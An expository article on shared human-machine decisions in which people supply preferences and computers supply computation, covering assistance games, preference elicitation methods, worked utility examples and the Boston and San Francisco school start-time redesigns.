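# Human-machine decision-making in which people supply preferences and machines supply computation

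## The idea and the terms it uses

In human-machine decision-making, people and a computer share a decision. One long-standing way to share it is for people to supply the preferences and the machine to supply the computation. The machine searches options that people cannot search themselves, but it relies on them to specify what matters. For example, a school district that can open each of twenty schools at one of three hours has about 3.5 billion possible timetables, far more than any committee could read. A computer can calculate the bus costs of each, but those costs don't determine how much upheaval for families a saved dollar would justify.

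The same gap appears in everyday tasks such as booking a trip. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* that the assistant has the flight and hotel prices, while the traveller has the preferences.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys other ways for a person and a machine to share a decision. The person may accept or override each machine prediction, a routing rule may send each case to one or the other, or the two may take turns correcting each other's reasoning. In all of these, the person and the machine answer the same question, such as whether a forum post is hate speech. When people supply preferences and machines supply computation, they answer different questions, and someone has to combine the answers to reach a decision.

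### From Licklider to assistance games

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described this division early and fairly fully in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. The machine would transform data, run simulations and, where there was enough basis for a formal analysis, make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action. In 1957 he tried to log his own working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent several hours converting six experimental results to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He hoped machines would take over this preparatory work, though his evidence was slight and he admitted that observing only himself made a poor sample.

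Licklider added that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought it quite possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain at most things, so he based his division of labour largely on what each did better. The argument for it today is stronger, because even a machine that beat people at every kind of reasoning would still have to find out what they want, which is a fact about them. Licklider also doubted that people could always state a problem before handing it over. He wanted the computer to help while they were still formulating it, by turning up flaws and surprises. This complicates any model in which people settle their preferences before the machine computes a decision.

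Decision analysis, which took shape in the same decade, gave people a way to state preferences in a form that a calculation can use. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he and Ronald Howard of Stanford settled on the name independently in the mid-1960s. In the summer of 1964 Raiffa reviewed the methods of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and found that its reports often neglected competing objectives and so optimised the wrong thing. His student Ralph Keeney did most to develop his remedy, which grew into multi-attribute utility theory, a way to express in one number how good an outcome is on several goals. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, describes the general procedure as representing both the decision-maker's information and their preferences.

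Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divides the procedure into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. He considered the third step the weakest. Simulation models already produced probabilities, and evaluation was fairly straightforward once the numbers existed, but decision-makers usually weighed the model's output against their preferences in their heads. In one case, Keeney instead quantified the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for the blood bank at the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Each order traded the risk of running short against the risk of letting blood pass its legal life of 21 days. He questioned her and wrote down a function of those two quantities that, in his judgment, represented her preferences reasonably well. She had no scientific training, and he thought the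 interviews went smoothly, but he offers no measure of success beyond his own impression.

Keeney's method requires an analyst to interview the decision-maker. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) replaces the interview with observation. Its assistant observes the whole situation and everything the person does, but not the person's goal, such as which dish they are cooking or which folder they are trying to reach. It infers from the person's actions which goals are likely, then takes a helpful step or does nothing. In two game-like environments and a folder-navigation task, the assistant substantially reduced people's effort. However, the model treats the person's behaviour as a fixed rule, so it doesn't account for people acting differently because an assistant is watching.

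People act differently when they want an observer to learn. Someone teaching another person to make coffee, for example, slows down, explains, and points out where the spare filters are, rather than making it as efficiently as possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes this kind of teaching in its model. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, and the cooperative version is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human's preferences determine that reward, and only the human knows them, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own; if the human wants coffee, the robot should fetch it without wanting coffee itself. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

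Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors open with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He wrote in 1960 that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, we need to be certain that the aim we gave it is the one "which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors attribute the problem to missing information. An employee may serve an employer badly because the employee has other desires, but a robot, they argue, goes wrong only because nobody can write down the correct reward function. This is an assumption of their model and may not hold for a particular machine.

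For years, methods for solving problems in this framework lagged behind the framework itself. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version. They also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of what the best pair of strategies would earn.

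### Three timetables

Suppose a school district has narrowed its choice to three timetables, A, B and C. It cares about savings (how much money a timetable frees) and stability (how little it disrupts families' current schedules). Each timetable has a score on each goal, from 0 for the worst of the three to 1 for the best.

A, B and C are the *feasible options*: the decisions that are possible, whatever anyone prefers. A timetable that needs more buses than the district can obtain is not among them, however popular it would be. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes, including how much of one good they would give up for another. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For the district the rule is

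utility = w × savings + (1 − w) × stability.

Here w is the *trade-off weight*, which sets how much one goal counts against another. Its meaning depends on how the scores are scaled. If w is 0.8, a move from the worst savings score to the best counts four times as much as the same move in stability. Adding the two terms also assumes that the goals do not interact, so a gain in savings is worth the same whether stability is high or low. Keeney calls this the additive form, in which the weights sum to one, and advises checking its assumptions with the decision-maker before using it.

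The *teacher* is the person who conveys the preferences, here perhaps the superintendent. The *learner* is the machine that infers them. At the start the learner has the scores but not w. It has a *belief* instead, which is a set of probabilities over what the person might want. If the belief is that w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the expected utility of a timetable is the average of its utilities under those three weights.

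| Timetable | Savings | Stability | Utility if w = 0.2 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.8 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Without further information, B is the best choice. If the district knew its own weight w, it would pick a different timetable two times out of three, choosing A at 0.8 and C at 0.2. B is still the best choice without that knowledge because it falls only 0.2 short of the best timetable when it is wrong, whereas A falls 0.6 short when w is 0.2.

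Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same weighted form for a robot that makes paperclips and staples for someone whose preference between them it does not know. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If it believes the weight is one half on average, the mixed batch has an expected worth of 50 and a single-item batch 45, so the robot should also compromise and make 50 of each.

The timetable calculation assumes equal probabilities, to represent a learner that has not yet asked anything. It also assumes that one unit of utility is the same amount whichever weight is true. Utility numbers have no natural scale, so whoever sets up the problem has to choose how the units compare. Stretching the scale for the case w = 0.8 could make A come out ahead without changing any preferences.

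### Autonomy, trust and trustworthiness

*Autonomy* is the range of choices a machine may make and carry out without a person approving each one. A program that prints the table above has almost none. One that recommends B has little more, since a person must still act. One that puts B into effect and tells the bus depots has much more, and one that also reworks the timetable every term without being asked has the most. All four do the same arithmetic, but a wrong weight does more harm as autonomy increases, because fewer people see the choice before it takes effect.

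People usually treat how much autonomy to grant a system as a question of trust, but the word covers three separate things. *Trust* is a person's attitude to the system. *Reliance* is acting on its output. *Trustworthiness* is the system's property of doing what people rely on it to do, within known limits. People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, in *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, describe self-driving car accidents in which the drivers were so confident in the car that they were asleep or watching videos and could not see its emergency alerts. Punzi and colleagues list both over-reliance and the opposite problem, in which people distrust an algorithm and don't use it. A survey showing that users trust a timetabling program is therefore not evidence that the program is trustworthy.

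The phrase "within known limits" matters in the definition. Suppose the program estimates the cost of ordinary bus routes well but ignores transport for disabled pupils. If the district knows this, it can plan those journeys by hand and rely on the program for the rest. If it does not, the same program, with the same accuracy, will leave those journeys out of the plan. Ramchurn and colleagues set a wider standard, under which a partnership is trustworthy by design if its human and machine members can rely on one another, organise themselves around each other's strengths and weaknesses, and answer for what they do. This standard applies to the people as well as the machine, so a partnership with a sound machine could fail it if people used the machine carelessly.

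### The claim and its premises

The argument for letting a machine of this kind act on its own is that autonomy is trustworthy when people supply the machine's goals, can still correct those goals, and can check the computation the machine uses to pursue them.

Each condition guards against a different failure. If a bus contractor quietly set w to 0.9, the program could compute correctly and still serve the wrong party. If the district set the weight but nobody could change it afterwards, an early misunderstanding would affect every later timetable. If nobody could check the computation, a programming error that ranked C first would look like a deliberate choice to favour stability.

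The claim rests on several premises, and any of them could be false in a given case.

1. People have preferences to convey, or can form them with help. There is reason for care here. When Raiffa and his colleagues asked engineers and marketing specialists for probabilities, they told them to expect incoherent answers, and used the incoherence to make them think harder. Answers about values may be no steadier.
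2. What people say and do carries information about those preferences, and the learner interprets it roughly correctly. A learner that took a slow, deliberate demonstration of coffee-making for a love of slowness would draw the wrong lesson from good evidence.
3. The people concerned can be treated as one decision-maker. A district contains parents, teachers and drivers, and a single w may hide a quarrel among them. The assistance game of 2016 has one human in it; its inventors mention groups with competing objectives only as a possible extension.
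4. The machine has no aim that competes with serving the person. In an assistance game this is true by definition. In a real system someone has to establish it.
5. Corrections arrive in time and take effect. Somebody has to notice that a timetable is going wrong, have the standing to say so, and find that the machine gives way.
6. Checking is easier than searching. This is only partly true. Confirming that timetable B needs no more buses than the district has, and that its scores are right, may take an afternoon. Confirming that none of the other 3.5 billion is better can be as hard as the original search.
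7. The question of what matters can be separated from the question of what is possible and what would follow. The example assumes as much when it gives the machine the scores and leaves only w to the district. But someone decided that savings and stability were the goals, that stability meant familiar hours and not, say, familiar bus drivers, and that only three timetables deserved a hearing. Those decisions shape the result as surely as the weight does, and the formula does not show who made them.

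## Dividing the decision between people and machine

The first step in building such a system is to list every input the decision needs and who supplies it. A first list for the school district might look like this.

| Input | In the timetable example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Savings and stability | People |
| A measure for each goal | Average minutes by which start times move | Both |
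| Trade-off weight | w | People |
| Limits that may not be crossed | No school moves by more than an hour | People |
| Facts about what is possible | The number of buses | Both |
| Predictions | Bus journey times, the cost of a timetable | Both |
| Search | Going through 3.5 billion timetables | Machine |
| Arithmetic | The utilities of A, B and C | Machine |

One test for each row is whether two people who knew all the same facts could still reasonably give different answers. They could disagree about w, so people supply it. Once they agree on w, the utility of timetable A follows by arithmetic, so the machine calculates it.

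Another test is who has the knowledge. Zhen Lian, who worked on San Francisco's school hours, notes in a talk, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, that researchers who can solve the optimisation problem lack the policymakers' insight into the policy. People's knowledge may also improve the machine's share of the work. In a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let people adjust the inputs to the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, profits rose by 4.92 per cent on average, and the adjustments helped most with high-margin products and those with little sales history. Predictions appear under "both" in the table for this reason: a depot manager, for example, may know about roadworks that the traffic data does not yet show.

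Limits need particular care because they are easy to confuse with facts. If w is 0.8, a large enough saving can make up for a loss of stability, but no saving can make up for a move of more than an hour if the district has ruled such moves out. A longer move is still feasible, though, and the district could change its mind. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) separates chosen limits from facts in its model of school scheduling. The set of possible decisions contains every way of giving each school exactly one start time, and the decision-maker chooses the objectives and softer constraints. If a programmer instead enters a chosen limit as a fact, officials may never learn that they could relax it.

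### Boston, 2017

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools each morning. Most of these start times dated from 1990. About 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, which medical research links to poor sleep and worse health, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00.

The district set the goals. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe a public engagement process that began in 2016 and suggested four main objectives:

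- have as many high school students as possible start after 8:00;
- have as few elementary pupils as possible finish after 4:00;
- give priority to schools with many special education pupils;
- save on transport and spend the money in classrooms.

The district also wanted to meet these objectives equitably. The three researchers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built an algorithm that combined them in a weighted average, with weights representing policymakers' priorities. This is the same kind of formula as the one with w, but with more goals. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district compared several scenarios before picking one labelled "Optimal". Boston's officials therefore chose from a range of options, but families saw only the result.

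The School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously for the new policy on 6 December 2017, and the district announced each school's hours the next day. The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. It would have saved another $12 million a year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. But it would have changed the start times of about 85 per cent of schools, with a median change of one hour. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 17 elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more and that nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan. In a letter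 printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that it caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The district held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people through these and other efforts, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. But she also finds that the consultations did not make clear how the changes would affect pupils' own schedules, and that families could not try out the model. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) adds that few parents understood that later high schools would mean earlier elementary schools. People could therefore support each goal without knowing what they would have to give up for it. None of the four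 main objectives measured disruption, so two timetables could score the same on them even if one changed start times at twice as many schools.

Some protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms", but the district kept using the same team's bus-routing algorithm, which had already taken about 50 buses off the road. This suggests that the new hours caused most of the anger, though Joi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, thought the use of an algorithm upset people too.

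### San Francisco, 2021

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, worked with Lian on San Francisco's schools three years later. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the district's chief of operations contacted him in December 2020, and the district had new start times by April 2021.

Several parties set the goals. The state legislature had already required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. The district also wanted lower bus costs and time for teachers to plan together. Officials worked out other priorities and limits while they used the system, so they did not have to settle everything beforehand.

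The researchers replaced Boston's detailed model of bus routes with a simpler approximation of transport costs. This let the computer produce a good timetable in tens of seconds, instead of the 30 minutes needed with Boston's model. The researchers used the approximation to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand good options, and built a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick the constraints they wanted and see the best timetables that met them. Delarue says the aim was to find timetables that were "good enough" and did not wreck the bus budget, rather than a single best one. The timetable that officials chose had many nearby elementary schools finish at the same time, so teachers from different schools could train together.

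In a paper with the same title as Lian's talk, Lian, Delarue and Martin (2025) report that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. When the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD, 2021) announced the changes, it listed 79 schools whose start times would move and 48 whose start times would stay the same. The paper's higher count may include schools that kept their start times, since every school got a weekly early-release day. The district expected to save about $3 million a year, less than the paper reports.

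The change was much milder than Boston's. Only 15 of the 127 schools in the announcement moved by an hour or more, and the median change among the 79 that moved was between 40 and 50 minutes.

The evidence on satisfaction comes from a survey of families and staff in spring 2022. Lian, Delarue and Martin put its size at approximately 27,000 people. *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from their publisher, INFORMS, gives nearly 28,000 and says that a majority approved of the changes. But *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student analysis of the survey, counts 6,304 responses. The larger figures may be the number of people invited, in which case fewer than a quarter replied.

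Patel found an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Satisfaction depended heavily on whether respondents had got the start time they wanted. Parents whose school had their first choice averaged 4.09, those with their second choice 2.73, and those with their third 1.84. The district (SFUSD 2022) invited only families and staff of elementary and K-8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools, so the survey provides little evidence about high schools, where later starts were the main health benefit.

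### Why the two cities are hard to compare

Letting officials explore the options may have helped San Francisco succeed, but other differences between the cities could also explain the result. San Francisco had to change many of its schools' hours by July 2022 to obey state law, while Boston could keep its old timetable. Because of the pandemic, San Francisco's schools had also not used their normal schedules for more than a year, so families had less settled routines to disrupt. Delarue called it a chance to start with "a clean slate". The researchers had also seen one plan fail by then.

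The smaller changes in San Francisco probably helped too, but they may partly result from the method. Officials who can see how much disruption each timetable would cause can choose a less disruptive one. Two cities are too few to separate this effect from that of San Francisco's easier starting point. Most of the published accounts also come from the people who designed both systems, or from their universities and publisher.

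The Boston case alone supports only the narrower conclusion that a district can consult thousands of people about its goals and still not learn what they will object to, because many objections arise only when people see a particular timetable.

### Three ways to arrange the exchange

People and machine can contribute in three orders. People can state their preferences before the machine computes anything, they can choose from options the machine has computed, or the two can take turns.

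In a **preferences-first** division, people set the goals, weights and limits, and the machine returns the best option. Boston's School Committee approved a policy of this kind in December 2017, which required future school timetables to optimise a published set of criteria. The main argument for this division is fairness, because people commit to a rule before they know which schools will gain, and anyone can later check whether the timetable follows it. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when a district changes hours one school at a time, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. Stating preferences once also takes little of people's time.

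The weakness is that people must already know what they want. This assumption caused trouble in a different system, San Francisco's algorithm for assigning pupils to schools. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) explains that the algorithm's designers expected families to already have preferences over all the schools and to report them truthfully. The district eventually voted to stop using the algorithm.

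People may also spend effort on precision that makes no difference. In the three-timetable example, A is best if w is above 0.6, C is best if w is below 0.4, and B is best in between. A committee arguing over whether w should be 0.45 or 0.55 would get B either way, but could not know this until somebody did the calculation.

**A computed menu.** The machine works out a set of good options and people pick one. Nobody has to specify weights, and people can consider factors the model leaves out. A principal might reject a timetable because it clashes with an after-school programme the designers didn't know about. Boston used this arrangement in 2021 for a summer programme for pupils with special needs. According to Bertsimas and Delarue, in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, the district compared the costs of several scenarios and selected one. They doubt that a district with a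 broad school-choice programme would adopt a purely optimised plan in full, but think such a plan is a useful baseline for judging current policy.

However, whoever builds the menu has a good deal of power. If the computer keeps only timetables with low bus costs, people will never see one that costs slightly more but suits them much better. Their choice among A, B and C doesn't show whether they would have preferred a fourth timetable that the computer discarded.

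People and machine can work in rounds. People state some preferences, the machine proposes an option, and people respond by changing a weight or adding a limit. San Francisco's spreadsheet worked roughly like this. The strongest argument for rounds is that people often discover what they want by looking at a concrete proposal. When Drossman and colleagues simulated this process with language models on San Francisco data, conversations reached the best timetable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a single exchange.

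People can also discover that an old rule is no longer worth keeping. Boston had long expected pupils to walk up to half a mile to a bus stop. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, the routing algorithm showed that the district could shorten the walk for younger pupils at minimal cost. Most pupils now walk no more than a fifth of a mile. The district might not have asked for this change in advance, because it could not have known how little it would cost.

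Rounds take more time, and they only work if the machine answers quickly. Officials will try far fewer timetables if each one takes half an hour instead of half a minute. Lian, Delarue and Martin model policymakers and researchers as two teams that delay each other, and conclude that making the teams less dependent on each other matters more than making either one faster. In practice, this means investing in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

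Rounds also give people more chances to manipulate the result. An official who favours timetable A can keep raising w until A ranks first, then present A as the computer's recommendation. A public record of every change to the weights and limits would make this easier to spot.

The best arrangement depends largely on how familiar the trade-off is. When people make a decision every day, such as how to route buses, they can reasonably set their preferences once and let the machine apply them. For a large and unfamiliar change, such as new hours for a whole city, rounds are safer. Once people have used the rounds to settle the weights and limits, the district can publish them as a rule and recover some of the accountability that comes from stating preferences first.

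### Where the clean split breaks down

All three arrangements assume that people handle the values and the machine handles the facts. Inputs that contain both are the most likely to be assigned to the wrong party.

Suppose the district measures stability by how many minutes schools move on average. One timetable moves every school by 20 minutes. Another moves one school in six by two hours and leaves the rest alone. Both average 20 minutes, so the computer treats them as equally stable, although the second would probably cause far more anger. A programmer who picks the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, how to share out the disruption.

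Boston's treatment of equity shows the same difficulty. The district compared the share of pupils in each racial group who would start between 8:00 and 9:00, a popular slot. Goodman reports that the plan would have given about 54 per cent of each major group such a start, whereas under the old hours white pupils did best, at 39 per cent. The plan was a clear improvement by this measure, but the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People opposed it because the change would be harder for lower-income households, which have less room to adjust to a new schedule. If an elementary school finishes earlier, parents may have to pay for childcare, and one Boston school charged $325 a month per child for its after-school programme.

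A forecast that looks purely technical can contain a value judgement. In Boston, the predicted number of buses a timetable needed depended on how early each bus had to reach its school. Unloading might take only three minutes, but Bertsimas and colleagues had buses arrive, for example, 10 or 15 minutes before the start of school, to allow for traffic. A longer buffer means fewer late pupils, but it ties up each bus for longer and so makes the timetable more expensive. Somebody has to decide how much punctuality is worth, and in this case that decision was part of an estimate of drop-off times. Leaving out the buffer would also be a value judgement, because it would mean accepting more late arrivals. It is better to show officials what buffers of 5, 10 and 15 minutes would cost and let them choose.

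The Boston team learned of some unusual constraints in time, but of others too late. It kept large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time because that could have caused dangerous crowding at transit stations. A week after the district published the school hours, Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, wrote that no school's hours should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. Ito notes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could also have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30 in the afternoon.

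Bertsimas and colleagues respond that their model can include the families' concerns as further objectives. It can, but only after somebody has raised them, and each new constraint involves a trade-off. Goodman points out that a more stable timetable for Boston would have been less equitable.

It also matters who raises objections. Ito describes a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 per cent. The district's earlier survey on start times had a similar bias, with lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. If designers wait for complaints, they will mostly hear from people with the time and confidence to complain. They would do better to take draft timetables to families at every school and ask what would make each one unworkable. This will not settle conflicts between families, but it will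 reveal more of them before the decision.

For inputs of this kind, the machine's designers can propose a measure, a buffer or a list of constraints, as long as they label it as a choice and show how the alternatives would change the result. People can then accept or replace it.

### What people want to delegate

Earlier research suggests that which tasks people want to hand over to a machine depends on their motivation, the difficulty of the task, its risks and their trust in the system. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI between April and July 2026. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. The ratings ran from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it) and showed how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

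People were most willing to delegate travel, with an average of 2.40, and communication, with 2.37. They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, with 1.51, and wanted no automation in nearly a third of those cases. Across all areas, they chose full automation 15 per cent of the time and none 16 per cent of the time. Personal finance had a middling average of 2.07, but people were divided on it, with 17 per cent of answers for full automation and almost 19 per cent for none.

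Trust in the AI system was the factor most strongly linked to wanting to delegate. A one-point increase in trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

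Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. About 66 per cent of the answers asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself, with about a quarter asking for both. One person wanted it to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep some involvement or the final say. Their figures support the AI's role better than the human one, because only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or control. Other people may have assumed they would keep it, but the survey cannot show that.

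Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

These answers are about hypothetical systems, and 62 per cent of respondents to the 2026 survey already had a positive attitude to AI, so the general public may be more reluctant. Most of the tasks were also personal, such as booking a trip or managing money. A school timetable affects thousands of families who never chose to delegate anything, and an official's approval is not a substitute for theirs. Approval is also only a safeguard if the person giving it can see what they are approving. In Boston, the School Committee voted for the new policy the day before families could look up their own school's hours.

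## Choosing how people express their preferences

Once a district decides that people will supply the trade-off weight w, it has to choose how they will express it. A superintendent could teach the learner in at least six ways.

| Form of teaching | What the superintendent does |
|---|---|
| Stated weight | Says that w is 0.8 |
| Rating | Gives timetable A 8 out of 10 and timetable C 5 |
| Pairwise comparison | Says that A is better than C |
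| Demonstration | Draws up a timetable by hand |
| Correction | Takes timetable B and moves one school 20 minutes later |
| Plain language | Says "we need the money, but some of these changes are brutal" |

### Stated weights and ratings

Stating a weight takes seconds, and the computer can use the number directly. But people tend to say how important a goal is in general, whereas the formula needs a weight that reflects how much the differences among the available options matter. Suppose the three timetables differ in cost by only $50,000. A superintendent who cares far more about money than stability may still not want w to be 0.8, because switching from the most expensive timetable to the cheapest would save so little.

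*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, recommends swing weighting for this reason. A swing weight reflects both the importance of a goal and the gap between the best and worst options on it. To find one, the superintendent imagines a timetable with the worst score on both goals and says which score they would raise to its best first. If they pick savings, and consider raising stability from its worst score to its best a quarter as valuable, w is 0.8.

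This still requires people to know their own weights, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several respects, the way rental homes do, and then describe how they had chosen. Across five studies, the descriptions often matched the choices closely, and more closely than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, but accuracy varied a lot. Gombolay (2024) is more pessimistic in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*. He cites research in which people's accounts of their actions differed from what they did, and notes that experts may not think in rules they can put into words. A superintendent who has never chosen a timetable for a whole city has no past choices to describe, so the results from the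 five studies may not apply.

Rating a whole timetable takes less self-knowledge than assigning weights, and it gives some idea of how strongly people feel. However, one person's 8 may be another person's 6, and the same person may rate more generously after seeing a terrible timetable. The learner therefore can't determine whether a three-point gap is large without information about how the superintendent uses the scale.

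### Pairwise comparisons

Comparisons avoid the problem of scales. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers use them widely because they assume people find them easier to give than absolute scores. But each comparison reveals little. Even if the superintendent never makes mistakes, preferring A to C shows only that w is above 0.5, and B would still be the best timetable if w were 0.55.

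People may therefore have to answer many questions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) measured the effort this takes with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a kitchen robot and expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. A questionnaire took them about 4 minutes on average. There were 153 pairs of settings to compare, and they completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Commenting in their own words took about 6 minutes, and they found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. A system that selected its questions would need fewer comparisons, so the experiment is close to the worst case for pairwise comparison.

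Comparisons look much better when the alternative is physical work. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparison questions about a robot rated the physical demand 3.8 on average on a standard workload questionnaire. In an earlier study, people who guided a robot's arm by hand rated it 31.7. Each group had only 12 people, but the gap is large. The researchers also found no evidence that answering the questions was more mentally tiring than guiding the arm.

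### Demonstrations and corrections

A demonstration can reveal a lot, because it implies that the person prefers the course they took to every other course available. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, calculated how far different kinds of feedback narrow down a person's possible preferences. Demonstrations narrowed them the most when there were only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited, because a person can compare any two courses of action, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate. Emergency stops, in which a person halts the machine, narrowed them the least in both cases.

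These calculations assume that people are good at the task. Nobody can search 3.5 billion timetables by hand, so a timetable the superintendent draws up will probably contain flaws they would gladly remove. The learner can't easily distinguish such a flaw from a preference. Skilled people also differ. Gombolay describes research on commercial pilots who flew the same task so differently that modeling each pilot separately was more practical than pooling their data.

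Corrections take less effort, because the machine provides a starting point and people change only what they dislike. A correction shows that a person prefers the new version to the old one, but not why. If the superintendent moves a school 20 minutes later, they may want to spare families an early start or know that two schools share a sports field. A learner whose model includes only savings and stability will attribute the change to one of those.

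*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) examines how robots can learn about features that matter to people but are missing from their models. For example, a robot bringing someone coffee may consider only the efficiency of its movement and the angle of the cup, while the person wants it to keep away from an expensive laptop. Bobu's robots estimate how well their existing features explain what a person did. If the features explain it poorly, the model is probably missing one, which the person can teach directly.

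### Plain language

The main advantage of plain language is that people can mention things the designers left out. They can also explain in one sentence a preference that an additive formula like the district's can't represent. Shankar and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them.

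Plain language is also the most ambiguous way to express a preference. "That scared me, it's too fast!" could mean that the robot should always move slowly, or only that it should slow down near the person. Shankar and colleagues use a language model to infer the physical or psychological need behind a comment, and then turn it into rules for the robot. Occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people wanted.

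For the school district, it would make sense to first ask people to describe in plain language which goals and limits matter, and then use swing weights or comparisons to settle the trade-off.

### Turning an answer into a belief

To learn from an answer, the machine needs a *choice model*, which is an assumption about how preferences produce a person's answers and actions. The most common one is logistic:

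probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(x) − U(y))))

U(x) is the person's utility for x, and β measures how consistently they pick the better option. They choose at random if β is 0 and almost always choose the better option if β is very large. In between, they make more mistakes when the two options are close in utility.

Suppose the learner starts with equal beliefs in the three possible weights, β is 5, and the superintendent says that A is better than C. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, multiplying each one by the probability of that answer under that weight, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

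| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| U(A) − U(C) | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Probability of answering "A" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

A's expected utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.68, and C's falls to about 0.32. B's stays at 0.6, so one answer changes the recommendation from B to A.

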